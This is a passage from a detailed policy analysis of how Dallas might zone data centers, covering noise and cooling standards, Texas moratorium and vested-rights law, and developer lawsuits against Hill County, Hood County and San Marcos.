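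A rule that depends on abutting land could also miss the data center behind the best-documented noise complaint inside Dallas. The facility that Joppa residents complain about is a quarter-mile from homes, so it might not border a residential district. Because it is small, it might also belong to a class that the additional standards don't cover. A rule that applied within a set distance of homes would cover more of these cases.

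### A 300,000-square-foot building beside houses

Suppose a developer owns an empty lot in an industrial district, with houses directly behind it, and plans a 300,000-square-foot data center with 30 megawatts of servers. This would be an infill project in the second size class. The table is based on the assumption that staff apply the additional standards to it.

| Matter | Old rule (Chapter 51) | Draft with additional standards |
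|---|---|---|
| Council approval | None | None, unless the city adds an SUP |
| Noise limit at the back fence | 56 dBA by day, 49 at night, or background plus five if higher | The same |
| Evidence about noise | None in advance | A 72-hour study before development and another study after |
| Cooling | Any type | Closed-loop or water-free |
| Buffer beside the houses | No special distance for data centers | A residential rule, with its terms unclear |
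| Parking | 60 spaces, and more if it has offices | Unclear |

If the rooftop and yard equipment together produces 65 dBA at 50 feet, it would need to be about 315 feet from the fence to meet the 49 dBA night limit, because sound from a compact source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. With a wall that blocked ten decibels, 100 feet would be enough. Sound from a long bank of fans fades more slowly at close range, so a real design would need more room or better walls. Under the old rule, the developer faces the same limit but might not do this calculation until the neighbors complain.

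The cooling rule would make a larger difference. At full load, the servers produce 720 megawatt-hours of heat a day. A cooling tower that removed all of it by evaporation would use around 280,000 gallons of water a day, as much as about 900 households using 300 gallons each. A dry closed-loop system would save nearly all of that water.

How much more electricity dry cooling uses depends on the design and the weather. Suppose the evaporative system needs 4.5 megawatts to run and the dry one needs 7.5. The extra 3 megawatts would come to 72 megawatt-hours a day, or about $2.1 million a year at $80 per megawatt-hour if the gap lasted all year, though it would probably be smaller in winter. Generating the extra power would also use water. A gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, which would be about 14,000 gallons a day here, or 5 percent of the water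 saved. In this example the rule clearly saves water, but the developer has to pay for the extra power and the grid has to supply it.

The building would also need backup power. Diesel generators burn about 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so running the servers alone during an outage would take 2,100 gallons an hour. Chapter 51 caps exposed aboveground tanks at 11,000 gallons, which would be enough for about five hours. It is unclear whether the new category would keep that rule.

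Staff could also decide that infill projects of this size should stay by right without the additional standards. The developer could then use evaporative cooling and skip both studies, and neighbors would gain little from the new category. Most colocation and enterprise data centers fall in this size class, so its treatment matters more than that of the million-square-foot class.

### What zoning can and cannot control

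Zoning lets Dallas control where a data center goes, how big it is and how close it sits to homes. The city can also use zoning to regulate some of the equipment, as the old limits on fuel tanks show. Zoning gives the city very little control over the electricity system that supplies the building.

Grid connections are a state matter, as Governor Abbott's August moratorium showed. It interrupted an ERCOT study called "batch zero," meant to determine how and where planned data centers could connect, according to Focal News. The City of Fort Worth's *Ordinance Amending Ch. 14 Data Centers* (2026), a draft that cites the governor's audit, would set filing requirements for developers. A city can ask an applicant for documents about its power supply, but it can't create capacity or move a project up ERCOT's queue.

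A land use category cannot hold down power bills either. Most Dallas households buy electricity from competing retailers, whose prices depend partly on the statewide wholesale market. A data center in Red Oak or West Texas affects that market much as one in Dallas does, so moving a project across the city line would barely change a Dallas customer's bill. Residents' concern about prices is legitimate, but it is one for the state to address.

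Zoning can determine whether a power plant may be built next to a data center. GEAA and Public Citizen suggested a separate definition for data centers built together with generating facilities. Chapter 51 already treats a generating plant as its own use, allowed by right only in heavy commercial and industrial districts, but its definition covers plants franchised by the city. A private gas plant serving one campus might not fit that definition, and the drafters could settle the question while they are amending the code.

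Dallas has more influence over water because it owns the utility. Fort Worth's recommendations include a water-impact statement before the city approves service or an incentive, and conditions on the service itself. Dallas could use similar terms for a data center that the zoning code allows by right. It could also attach conditions to a tax break, but they would apply only to developers who want one.

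The noise and cooling standards would apply to each project separately, so they would not limit the number of data centers in a neighborhood, which is what some residents want most. Matthews asked the city not to put any more data centers in Joppa: "Let this be our quota." Joppa could still get a second and third data center that each passed its noise study and used almost no water. To limit the number, the council would have to require a minimum distance between facilities, remove the use from some districts or decide each case through an SUP.

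## Developers' lawsuits against bans and pauses, and why zoning is different

Developers may sue a council that turns them away because it limits how many data centers a neighborhood gets. In 2026, developers sued two counties near Fort Worth. One of them, Hill County, dropped its one-year moratorium eight days after a developer sued. Dallas is in a much better legal position because Texas lets cities zone land but mostly denies counties that power, and because the Dallas staff proposal would keep data centers legal.

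### What counties can do

A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it. The Texas Legislature's *Local Government Code, Chapter 231* grants counties zoning power over named areas, such as part of Padre Island on the Gulf coast. Elsewhere, a county usually can't stop a landowner from building a data center on rural land. Kerr County, northwest of San Antonio, looked for ways to regulate data centers and settled for fire codes and a part-time fire marshal, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Kerrville's new rules effectively block data centers, battery storage*.

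The Texas Tribune found that 12 percent of existing Texas data centers are in unincorporated areas, outside any city, but nearly half of the planned ones are. Developers choose these areas partly because counties have little power over land use. Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the state treats its counties like "rural toddlers." Cheap land and room for large campuses also draw developers there.

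### How a city can pause development

A Texas city can adopt a moratorium under Chapter 212 of the Local Government Code, in which the Texas Legislature lists the findings, hearings and votes that a city needs first. The city has to justify the pause in writing on one of these grounds:

- New development would cause a shortage of water, sewer, storm drainage or street capacity. The city must show how close its facilities are to their limits and confine the pause to the areas that would run short.
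- The city has a significant need for other public facilities, such as police and fire stations. It must show that its existing rules and other alternatives would not work, and it must have a plan and schedule for fixing the problem.
- Existing rules can't keep new commercial development from harming public health, safety or welfare. The city must describe the harm, the area, the types of property affected and the new rules it intends to write.

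The first ground does not cover electricity, so a city could not use it to pause data centers because of a strained power grid. The commercial ground fits data centers best, because a city with no category for them in its code already has some evidence that its rules are inadequate.

The procedure is slow because the Texas Legislature tightened it in House Bill 2559, which took effect on September 1, 2025. The table shows the fastest schedule the law now allows, counted from the day the city publishes notice of the first hearing.

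| Step | Day |
|---|---|
| First public hearing | 30 |
| Second public hearing | 60 |
| First reading of the ordinance | 60 to 72 |
| Final reading and vote | 88 at the earliest |
| End of the pause, without an extension | 178 |
| Latest end, with extensions | 268 |

If Dallas had published notice on August 11, the date of the five members' memo, the council could not have adopted a moratorium until early November. House Bill 2559 also requires approval from three-fourths of all council members, or 12 of 15 in Dallas, so four opponents could block a moratorium.

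Under the old law, a city could stop accepting applications on the fifth business day after it published notice. House Bill 2559 repealed that temporary freeze, so developers now get about three months' warning. A moratorium can't stop projects already in progress or delay a zoning application filed before it takes effect. A city that announces one may therefore prompt developers to apply before it starts.

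A moratorium under the chapter can last no more than 180 days, including extensions. That limit once applied only to some moratoriums on commercial property, but it now covers all of them, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill. After a moratorium ends, the city must wait two years before adopting another that addresses the same harm or affects the same type of property or the same area. A landowner can request a waiver by offering to pay for the missing public facilities, and the council must vote on the request within ten days.

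Two of Dallas's neighbors, Fort Worth and Denton, have pursued 90-day pauses anyway. Fort Worth's would begin in February 2027, six months after the council's first vote, according to Lopez's *Data center moratorium takes first steps* (2026). Denton's council voted 6–0 for its pause, according to The Dallas Focal's *Denton Council Unanimously Backs 90-Day Pause on New Data Centers* (2026).

The chapter covers moratoriums on residential and commercial property, but its definition of commercial property excludes land zoned for heavy industrial use. A city might argue that it can therefore pause data centers on that land without following the chapter's steps. A developer would answer that the city then has no clear authority for the pause. No court appears to have settled the question for data centers.

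### The power to zone

Chapter 211 of the Local Government Code lets a city regulate matters such as the location, use and height of buildings and the size of yards. The rules must follow the city's comprehensive plan, a long-range policy document, and must serve public health, safety or general welfare. The city has to give notice and hold hearings, but it doesn't have to prove a shortage of anything, and the rules don't expire.

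A simple majority of the council is usually enough to pass a zoning change, but under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 24*, passed in 2025, some changes need three-fourths of the council if enough affected owners protest. The threshold for a protest is based on how much land the signers own, so it is easier to organize one against rezoning a single block than against a citywide change in the code's wording.

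Texas courts also presume that zoning ordinances are valid. In *City of Pharr v. Tippitt* (1981), the Texas Supreme Court put a heavy burden on anyone who wants to overturn one. Courts must uphold a rule if reasonable people could disagree about whether it serves the public welfare. Requiring a noise study for a data center with cooling fans near houses should pass that test easily, and so should limiting water use in a state with recurring droughts.

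### Hill County's one-year moratorium

On May 12, 2026, Hill County's commissioners voted 3–2 to stop new data centers outside city limits for up to a year. The pause also covered energy storage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). Several builders had approached the county in the previous weeks, and residents worried about their water supply.

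The developer RCM Hill sued on May 27 in the Waco division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas. The defendants were the county, two commissioners, and County Judge Shane Brassell, the county's chief elected official. RCM Hill had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on rights to buy more than 800 acres and build a 1,235-megawatt data center, according to its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026).

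RCM Hill argued mainly that the county had no power to impose any development moratorium, and it could cite officials' own words as support. Before the vote, Brassell called the proposal "illegal" and Commissioner Jim Holcomb called it "against the law," according to the company's account of the meeting, reported in Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The Lakelander (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, the county judge had earlier confirmed in a letter that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit.

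According to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company also brought constitutional claims, accusing the county of taking its property without compensation, denying it due process and interfering retroactively with its contracts. It asked the court to void and block the moratorium and to order compensation, and it estimated its damages at more than $100 million. Much of that figure depended on timing, because the company feared that the pause would make it lose a place in ERCOT's "batch zero" grid connection study and delay its power supply by up to two years.

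The takings claim was less certain than the claim about county power. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a government must generally pay when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land. RCM Hill had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for farmland that appraisers valued at roughly $7,100. The rule in *Lucas* covers only a total loss, and without a data center the land would still be worth about 7 percent of the agreed price.

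RCM Hill could answer that its property was the right to buy the land, not the land itself. A permanent ban would make the contracts worthless, because nobody would pay for the right to buy $7,100-an-acre farmland for $100,000 an acre. But the moratorium was temporary, and in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month building moratorium as an automatic taking.

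The company also claimed a taking under the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 U.S. Supreme Court case. Under that test, a court weighs the owner's financial loss, the investments the owner reasonably made in reliance on the old rules, and the nature of the government's action. The county's written assurance to RCM Hill would have helped the company's argument.

The case ended before a judge ruled on any of this. On June 4, commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium and adopt a checklist for data center developers, Goldenstein (2026) reported. The company later withdrew the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees, according to KXXV, a local television station.

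Hill County's retreat set no precedent. K&L Gates wrote in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the repeal appeared to validate the argument that counties can't halt projects altogether. The firm advises developers and investors, but its conclusion is reasonable given what county officials had said. Still, a small county facing a $100 million claim might sensibly settle even with a good defense.

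Brassell considered the moratorium a partial success. He told Goldenstein that some of the less desirable projects left the county and that commissioners gained time to write the checklist. Developers now have to disclose their projects' effects on infrastructure, traffic and resources, though it is still unclear whether the county has the authority to require even these disclosures.

### Hood County's disputes over individual projects

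In February 2026, Commissioner Dave Eagle of Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, proposed a six-month pause on new industrial development, including data centers. Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney revealed a letter from state Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who chairs the Senate Committee on Local Government. Bettencourt had asked the state attorney general to investigate counties that tried to impose moratoriums. The commissioners rejected the pause 3–2, The Texas Tribune reported, and a second attempt that month failed by the same margin.

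Bettencourt cited House Bill 2559, which he had sponsored in the Senate. The bill regulates cities, so a county can't violate it, but it indirectly supports his argument because the Legislature wrote a detailed procedure for city moratoriums and gave counties nothing similar.

Hood County had a better argument than Hill County. A 1999 state law gives it special powers to protect Lake Granbury's watershed, and commissioners review developers' concept plans under that law. According to Texas Scorecard, State Representative David Cook told the commissioners that they had the power to adopt a pause and had once adopted one for four months. Cook was running for a Senate seat that includes Hood County, so he had a reason to side with its residents. The commissioners asked the attorney general to clarify the law, but no answer has been reported.

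Two groups of developers sued Hood County over particular projects. Pacifico Energy had won approval of its concept plan for Fort Spunky, an 862-acre campus on the Brazos River. The local water utility then refused to serve it, and commissioners voted 3–2 to revoke the approval. Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan* (2026) also covered the revocation.

About three weeks later Pacifico sued, arguing that the county had no power to reject a project over its water supply. Pacifico called the decision "unlawful and premature," asked the court to block the county's actions and sought at least $250,000. It probably filed in state court, where plaintiffs choose from standard brackets for the money they seek and one starts at $250,000, so the figure is a poor estimate of what Pacifico thought it had lost. The suit was pending in June 2026, and there is no report of a ruling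 since.

National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital brought the other suit. They planned two campuses, Project Red and Project Yellow, on 677 acres beside existing power plants. Commissioners twice delayed a vote on the plans to ask for more information. The developers argued that the plans were automatically approved under state law because the county had not acted within 30 days.

State District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed that suit on July 14, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The 30-day deadline covers "development plans," which the statute defines by listing documents such as plats and site plans. The county successfully argued that the two concept plans were not on the list. The developers have appealed to the state's Second Court of Appeals, according to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data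 Center Lawsuit*. The group opposes new data center regulation, so it had some reason to play down the county's victory, but it accurately describes the ruling as a narrow one about statutory wording.

The dismissal let the county keep reviewing the projects but neither approved nor rejected them. In August, Fort Worth Weekly described them as stalled for the time being.

A developer can also get results without suing. In January 2026, Hood County gave conditional approval to Ryan Hughes's proposed 2,100-acre Comanche Circle campus. Hughes wrote to the county in April, arguing that it had no power even to require a concept plan. In June, the county voted 3–1 to approve the project without conditions (Rivas Valenzuela, *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting*, 2026). The county attorney explained that "we got to pick our battles here"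 (Marfa Public Radio, *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*, 2026).

The headline of Ruby's August article in the Dallas Observer, "Data center bans have been challenged," probably refers to Hill County. Of these suits, only RCM Hill's targeted a ban or pause; the Hood County developers were fighting decisions about their own projects. "Challenged" could also cover Bettencourt's objections to a ban in San Marcos, which had not led to a lawsuit.

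### San Marcos bans data centers through zoning

San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio, banned data centers without declaring a moratorium. On June 16, 2026, its council voted 4–3 to define data centers in its zoning code and make them ineligible everywhere in the city. San Marcos is one of 352 Texas cities with home rule, which gives larger cities broad power to govern themselves, according to *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers* (Ma, 2026).

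The council had rejected the same idea in the spring. Lorenzo Gonzalez, who first voted against it, brought it back. In a statement that KSAT quoted, he said he had hoped data centers would help a city where many families struggle, but that residents cared more about their neighborhoods and health than about "the speculative promise of future revenue."

Bettencourt told Ma that the ban was unlawful and that he planned to challenge it. "They should not use zoning to ban anything everywhere in the city," he said. He argued that the city had imposed a "de facto ban" that broke the 180-day limit in House Bill 2559. He also cited House Bill 2127, a 2023 law that limits cities' power to regulate some areas that state law already covers.

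Land use experts replied that House Bill 2559 doesn't apply, because San Marcos changed its zoning rather than declaring a moratorium. They have the better argument. Chapter 212 doesn't define "moratorium," so Bettencourt's reading is arguable, but the rest of the chapter describes a temporary measure. A city that wants an extension has to show progress toward solving a problem and say when the pause will end. Those requirements make little sense for a permanent list of allowed uses. If leaving a use off the list for every zoning district counted as a moratorium, a city could not keep any unwanted industry out for more than 180 days.

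Bettencourt also said that no court had ever upheld a ban on any kind of development. He cited no case for this claim, which is much broader than he needs. Paterson thought courts could "theoretically" uphold the San Marcos ban if it fits the city's comprehensive plan, although he thought House Bill 2127 complicated the question. The ban is probably lawful under Chapter 211, but I think it is less likely to survive a lawsuit than ordinary zoning, because the city has to defend the claim that data centers are unsuitable on every lot in the city.

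Court rulings on strip clubs and similar businesses are weak evidence against San Marcos, because those businesses have some free speech protection, which data centers lack. Texas lets cities keep such businesses away from schools and houses, and The Kerr County Lead noted that courts have accepted distance rules while scrutinizing outright bans.

Marfa Public Radio described a Michigan town that restricted data centers, came under legal pressure and settled, allowing the project. This was probably Saline Township, which the developer Related Digital sued in 2025 after the township refused to rezone farmland. The developer used a different argument, based on a Michigan law that generally forbids a local government from excluding a land use entirely where there is a demonstrated need for it. Texas does not appear to have a similar general rule, so a San Marcos developer would need another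 basis for suing.

No lawsuit over San Marcos's ban has been reported, possibly because no developer had a data center project pending inside the city when the ban passed. In February the council had refused to annex a 200-acre site where Highlander SM One wanted to build a data center. A landowner who wanted to sell to a data center company could still sue, and so might the state. The Legislature could also settle the argument by changing the law.

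### Which claims would fail against Dallas

Dallas has zoning power, and its staff have proposed a category that still allows data centers. The table compares the main claims in these disputes with that proposal.

| Developer's claim | Where it came up | Strength against the Dallas proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The government has no power over the use | Hill and Hood counties | Very weak, because Chapter 211 lets cities regulate uses |
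| The rule is an unlawful moratorium | San Marcos | Very weak while the city keeps processing applications |
| The city can't exclude a use everywhere | San Marcos | Irrelevant if suitable sites remain |
| The government missed a deadline | Hood County | Possible for a plat, but unrelated to the new category |
| The rule takes property | Hill County | Usually weak, but stronger for someone with no other use for the property |
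| The government acted arbitrarily | Hill County | Possible, especially when the council refuses a permit |

The claim that the county lacked authority was the most damaging one in Hill County, but it poses the least risk to Dallas. A developer could argue that a particular standard exceeds the city's powers, perhaps because state law already covers the subject. If that argument succeeded, the standard would be struck down and the rest of the category would remain in place.

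The moratorium claim is weak because the five Dallas council members did not ask for a pause. It would get stronger if the planning department informally held data center applications until the council voted. A developer could then say that Dallas had imposed a moratorium without notice, hearings or the 12 votes a moratorium needs.

House Bill 2127 and the rights of developers who filed before a rule change could still limit what Dallas requires, but neither would give a developer the right to build a data center anywhere in the city.

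### Arbitrary permit decisions

Developers would most easily win cases about permits. If staff refused a permit for a by-right data center that met every written standard, the developer could appeal to the city's board of adjustment or ask a court to order the city to issue it. The council can reduce this risk by writing clear standards into the category, but the draft definition leaves "large amounts" undefined, which would invite disputes.

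A specific use permit (SUP) gives the council much more discretion. Texas courts generally treat a vote on an SUP as a zoning decision and defer to it, so a developer who is denied one would have to show that the council had no reasonable basis for the denial. That is difficult if the record contains a noise study or a warning from the water utility, and easier if the council heard only that residents dislike data centers.

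Suppose the council approves a 300,000-square-foot data center one year and refuses one of the same design across the street the next. The developer would say that the city treated identical projects differently. But neighbors would hear more noise from two buildings than from one, so the council would have a good answer if it had measured noise on the street already close to the nighttime limit. Miriam Matthews's request that Joppa's existing data center be its "quota" would be much easier to defend on the basis of measured noise than as a fixed limit of one.

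The SUP process also takes time. As RCM Hill's complaint shows, a project delayed for a few months at City Hall could lose its place in line for grid power. K&L Gates warned its clients that approval procedures can change a project's costs and schedule as much as a ban can. But an ordinary hearing that ends within a reasonable time gives a developer little to sue over, even if the delay is expensive.

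### A taking of property

Most Dallas landowners would have a weak takings claim because the industrial and commercial districts that allow data centers also allow many other businesses. Suppose a lot is worth $30 million to a data center company and $12 million to a warehouse builder. If the city refused the data center, the lot would lose 60 percent of its value, but the owner could still use it or sell it for $12 million, so the rule in *Lucas* would not apply. Under the *Penn Central* test, the owner would have to show more than a missed opportunity to sell at the higher price.

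Dallas has lost a takings case over land use before. In *City of Dallas v. Trinity East Energy* (2022), a Texas appeals court found that the city's prohibition of gas drilling was a taking because it made an existing lease worthless, according to The Kerr County Lead. The Texas Constitution also requires compensation when a government "damages" property for public use, which gives owners somewhat broader protection than federal law.

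The Trinity decision points to a legal risk for Dallas in some data center cases, but its facts were unusual. Trinity had leased its rights from the city, and the lease allowed only drilling. A landowner who can build a warehouse instead is in a different position. A company would be closer to Trinity's position if it had a long lease that permitted only a data center, or if it bought land after city officials assured it in writing that it could build one. Dallas can reduce that risk by being careful about giving written assurances while the rules are changing.

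Closing a finished data center because it failed its second noise study would be harder to defend than refusing to approve it at the start, because closure would destroy far more value. The city could still enforce its noise limits, since nobody has a right to break them, but a closure order would be easier to defend if the city first allowed time for repairs.

### Standards that add up to a ban

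Dallas could also lose its main legal advantage by accident. Even if the category lists data centers as an allowed use, the required distances from homes, schools and other data centers could rule out every otherwise eligible lot.

Kerrville, the seat of Kerr County, set out to exclude data centers through overlapping distance rules, which its council adopted in May 2026. Councilmember Jeff Harris said at the meeting that the rules could eliminate every possible site in the city. "So we don't want them," he said. Kerrville's officials believed this approach was safer than a ban. They may be right, because a court would look at each rule separately and could find a good reason for each. But Harris, like Hill County's officials, made statements that a plaintiff could quote in a complaint.

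Dallas could test for this before the council votes. Planning staff have maps of every zoning district and could count the lots that would remain available to small and large data centers under each proposed buffer distance. If a 350-foot buffer left dozens of workable sites, the city could use that count to show a court that data centers could still be built in Dallas. With only two sites left, the council would know it was close to adopting the San Marcos policy and could decide whether to defend it.

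## Which projects and buildings new rules could reach

A new data center category would apply in full only to projects that developers propose after the council adopts it. Texas law protects many earlier projects from later changes in local rules. It also makes closing an existing data center very expensive for a city, and the state can override some city rules. The 245-megawatt campus that Crow Holdings plans around Dallas Market Hall could fall partly under the old rules and partly under the new ones.

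### Which filing fixes the rules

Chapter 245 of the Texas Local Government Code gives developers vested rights, which means a city must judge a project by the rules in force when the developer first filed for it. According to Public.Law's *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 245.002*, the filing can be a permit application, a development plan or a plat (a map dividing land into lots). The rights begin before the city approves the filing or even checks that it is complete.

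The filing must give the city "fair notice" of the project. A plat application clearly does so if it describes a data center, but the developer's claim is weaker if it shows only lot lines, because staff could say they had no way of knowing what the developer meant to build. Texas courts have sometimes interpreted these filings in the developer's favor. In *Harper Park Two v. City of Austin* (2011), an appeals court sided with a developer who wanted to build a hotel under rules from 1985, although the city argued that the original plan had been for offices.

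A project's first filing also fixes the rules for its later permits. Suppose a developer files a plat for a data center on March 1, 2027, and the council adopts the new category on March 24. If the developer applies for a building permit in 2028, staff would still have to treat the building as a communications exchange facility.

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 245. Issuance of Local Permits* also defines "permit" to include contracts for service from a city-owned water utility. Dallas owns its water utility, so a developer who applied for water service to a specific data center might be able to claim protection from new rules before filing any building plans.

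Cities may enforce technical requirements on an application's form and content, according to FindLaw's *LOC GOV'T § 245.002. Uniformity of Requirements*. One Texas city's code, published as ZoningHub's *Scope of Regulations*, lets an application expire after 45 days if the applicant fails to supply missing documents. Such a rule stops a developer from using a nearly blank form to stay under the earlier rules, but a company with a real site and an engineer could comply easily.

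### Seven months to file

The five members filed their memo on August 11, 2026. If the council votes in late March 2027, about the earliest likely date, developers will have had more than seven months to file under the old rules. A moratorium would have been a poor way to stop filings during that period because state law requires so much notice.

Some landowners may rush to file, because a plat costs very little compared with a data center and land with a protected right to build one may sell for more. Developers can also learn what to avoid from the public hearings where residents comment on the new rules. But not every landowner will file quickly. A useful application requires control of a site and some engineering work, and a company with no power supply or customer may not want to pay for it.

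The protection can last for years. Section 245.005 lets a city set an expiration date for a dormant project, but the date must be at least five years after the first permit application, and it applies only if the developer has made no progress. Spending five percent of the land's appraised value on the project, not counting the land purchase, counts as progress. On a $20 million site that is $1 million, which a developer could easily spend on design, roads and utility lines. A city must first adopt an expiration rule, and it is unclear whether Dallas has one that would cover these projects.

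The council could shorten the window by splitting the work into two amendments. It could first define data centers and decide which ones need a specific use permit (SUP), then set noise and cooling standards in the second amendment. The first vote would still need hearings, and a hurried definition could create loopholes. But a short amendment could cover the largest projects, which the council would most regret missing.

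### Standards that could apply to projects already filed

Vested rights don't protect a developer from every new rule. Chapter 245 exempts zoning regulations that don't affect certain matters, including landscaping, open space, property classification, lot coverage and building size, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 245.004*. Dallas could therefore apply some parts of the staff proposal to a project a developer had already filed. The table shows how the exemptions would probably work.

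| Rule | Could it apply to a project already filed? |
|---|---|
| A new list of districts, or a requirement for an SUP | No, because it changes how the city classifies the property |
| A landscaped buffer or larger setback beside homes | Probably not, because it affects landscaping or the size of the building |
| A noise study | Arguable |
| Closed-loop or water-free cooling | Arguable |
| The city's existing noise limits | Yes, because they were already in force |
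| Updated building and fire codes | Yes in some cases, once the permit is two years old |
| Rules on connecting to city water | Probably, because the chapter exempts utility connection rules |

The dispute over noise studies and cooling would depend on the meaning of "property classification." A developer would argue that these standards apply only because the city has put the building in a new class. The city would respond that the term means a property's zoning district and the uses allowed there, and that a rule about chillers changes neither. The city's reading seems better, but no court appears to have applied the exemption to a data center.

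Dallas could strengthen its position by writing the cooling standard to cover any building with a large enough cooling plant, including a hospital or a factory. A developer could not then easily argue that the standard depended on the data center label. But a general standard would draw more opponents, some with good reasons for using evaporative cooling.

Another exemption covers rules that prevent the imminent destruction of property or injury to people, according to FindLaw's *LOC GOV'T § 245.004. Exemptions*. It would be hard to apply that exemption to rules on steady noise or high water use. It fits rules on fuel storage better, since a leaking diesel tank can start a fire.

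If staff applied the wrong rules, the developer could ask a court to order the city to use the right ones. Chapter 245 provides for court orders and declarations rather than damages, so a mistake would cost Dallas less than losing a takings claim. The developer might still lose months of construction time.

### Data centers that already operate

An existing data center becomes a nonconforming use if the council changes the zoning so that its district no longer allows data centers. Many buildings in Dallas may never become nonconforming. Staff have proposed continuing to allow some facilities by right, and a data center in a district that still allows the use would remain conforming even if a new building next door had to meet stricter standards. The risk is highest in office and retail districts, where the old rules were unusually permissive.

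The owner of a nonconforming data center could keep operating it, repair it and sign new customers. Owners in Dallas generally need approval from the city's board of adjustment to enlarge a nonconforming use, and an owner who shuts down for long enough can lose the right to continue it.

Those limits work better for a warehouse than for a data center, because a data center can expand without adding floor space. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation records describe a $108 million project to fit out about 95,000 square feet of an existing four-story data center, DA11, at 1990 North Stemmons Freeway. At 100 watts per square foot, that space would use 9.5 megawatts. If the operator later installed servers that used 300 watts per square foot, the load would rise to 28.5 megawatts in the same space. The new servers would need more cooling, and adding fans or generators outside might count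 as an enlargement. The drafters could settle the question by defining enlargement to include an increase in electrical load.

Owners will probably ask the council to declare all existing data centers conforming. Lenders dislike nonconforming buildings, partly because the owner may not be able to rebuild after a fire. Granting the request would avoid many disputes, but the council could ask for something in return, such as a noise study before any expansion.

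### What it costs to close one

Dallas used to close some nonconforming businesses through amortization, which gave the owner time to recover an investment before a set closing date. Hinga Mbogo lost a longtime auto repair shop on Ross Avenue after the city rezoned the area. The case helped build support for Senate Bill 929 in 2023.

Under that law, an owner whom a city orders to stop a nonconforming use can either take a payment from the city or keep operating until the business has earned the same amount. The payment covers the loss in the property's market value plus the direct costs of stopping, such as moving, demolition and ending leases.

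Forcing a data center to close could cost Dallas hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a building is worth $700 million in operation and $150 million empty, and closing it would cost another $60 million. Dallas would owe the owner $610 million, about 20 times the city's 2026 budget shortfall. The owner could instead keep the building open until it earned that amount, which would take ten years at $61 million a year.

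The council amended the development code in February 2025 to comply with the law, according to the City of Dallas' *Background information on GAF (2600 Singleton Blvd) and TAMKO* (2026). A consultant first calculates the sum, and the council then considers putting it into a dedicated fund. GAF and Tamko, which own the two industrial sites named in the November 2025 five-signature memo, are the current test cases. GAF makes asphalt shingles on about 23 acres in West Dallas. The memo's signers wanted to pay the consultant from the city's contingency reserve, which suggests that Dallas had no regular budget for these cases.

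Under Senate Bill 929, the city must also mail written notice to the owner and each occupant at least ten days before each public hearing if a proposed change would make a lawful use nonconforming. To send these notices, staff would need a list of existing data centers, which the city's old category never required. They could also have difficulty deciding which customers of a colocation center count as occupants.

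Public.Law's *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 211.013* contains an older limit on ordering the removal of existing property. It protects property used in a public service business when a city first adopts zoning, so it would rarely help a modern commercial data center.

For Joppa residents who object to the existing data center nearby, a noise complaint is a more realistic remedy than a zoning change, because the city can enforce its noise limits without paying the owner.

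### House Bill 2127 and the suit against Dallas

House Bill 2127, which critics nicknamed the "Death Star" bill, bars cities from regulating in fields that certain state codes already occupy. A Travis County judge declared it unconstitutional in August 2023, in a case brought by Houston and joined by San Antonio and El Paso. An appeals court threw out that ruling in July 2025 because the cities had not shown standing to sue, and it did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The law remained enforceable after that decision, and it is unclear whether the Texas Supreme Court has since taken up the question.

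On October 29, 2025, three Dallas residents sued the city under the law, asking a court to void 133 ordinances that the city itself had listed (Kyles, Rodriquez and Brown, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Original Petition*). The list comes from a memo the city sent to a legislator in 2023, while lobbying against the bill that became the law, and it names ordinances "that will be affected." The plaintiffs argue that this was an admission, because the law can affect an ordinance only by voiding it.

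That argument is overstated, because a city warning legislators about a bill has reason to list every ordinance that might be at risk, and a court still has to compare each one with state law. Dallas did repeal a few of the ordinances after the plaintiffs gave notice of the suit, which suggests that some of their complaints were sound. The outcome of the case is unclear.

The petition begins with insurance requirements for businesses such as ambulances, food trucks and valet parking. These requirements have little to do with zoning. House Bill 2127 covers fields occupied by eight state codes: agriculture, business and commerce, finance, insurance, labor, natural resources, occupations and property. The Local Government Code is not one of them. The law also makes an exception where another statute expressly authorizes a city's rule, as Chapter 211 does for zoning.

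The Property Code mostly covers matters such as leases, liens and homeowners' associations, so it is probably a weak basis for challenging zoning. A challenge to the Dallas proposal might do better to target its exclusion of cryptocurrency mining, because the Finance Code regulates some companies that handle digital assets. Dallas could reply that the code governs how those companies treat customers' money and doesn't regulate where mining operations are located.

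Even a weak claim could cause the city trouble. Kyles and colleagues sued in Denton County, which contains a small part of Dallas, and the law prevents a transfer to another county unless all parties agree. The law also waives the city's immunity and lets plaintiffs seek attorney fees. After giving the city three months' notice, a data center developer could sue under the same law in any of the five counties that contain part of Dallas.

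### The governor and the 2027 legislature

Vested rights do not exempt a project from Governor Greg Abbott's August 2026 moratorium on grid connections. Chapter 245 limits cities, counties and other local bodies but not the state, so a developer who has locked in Dallas's old zoning rules still has to wait for the state's audits.

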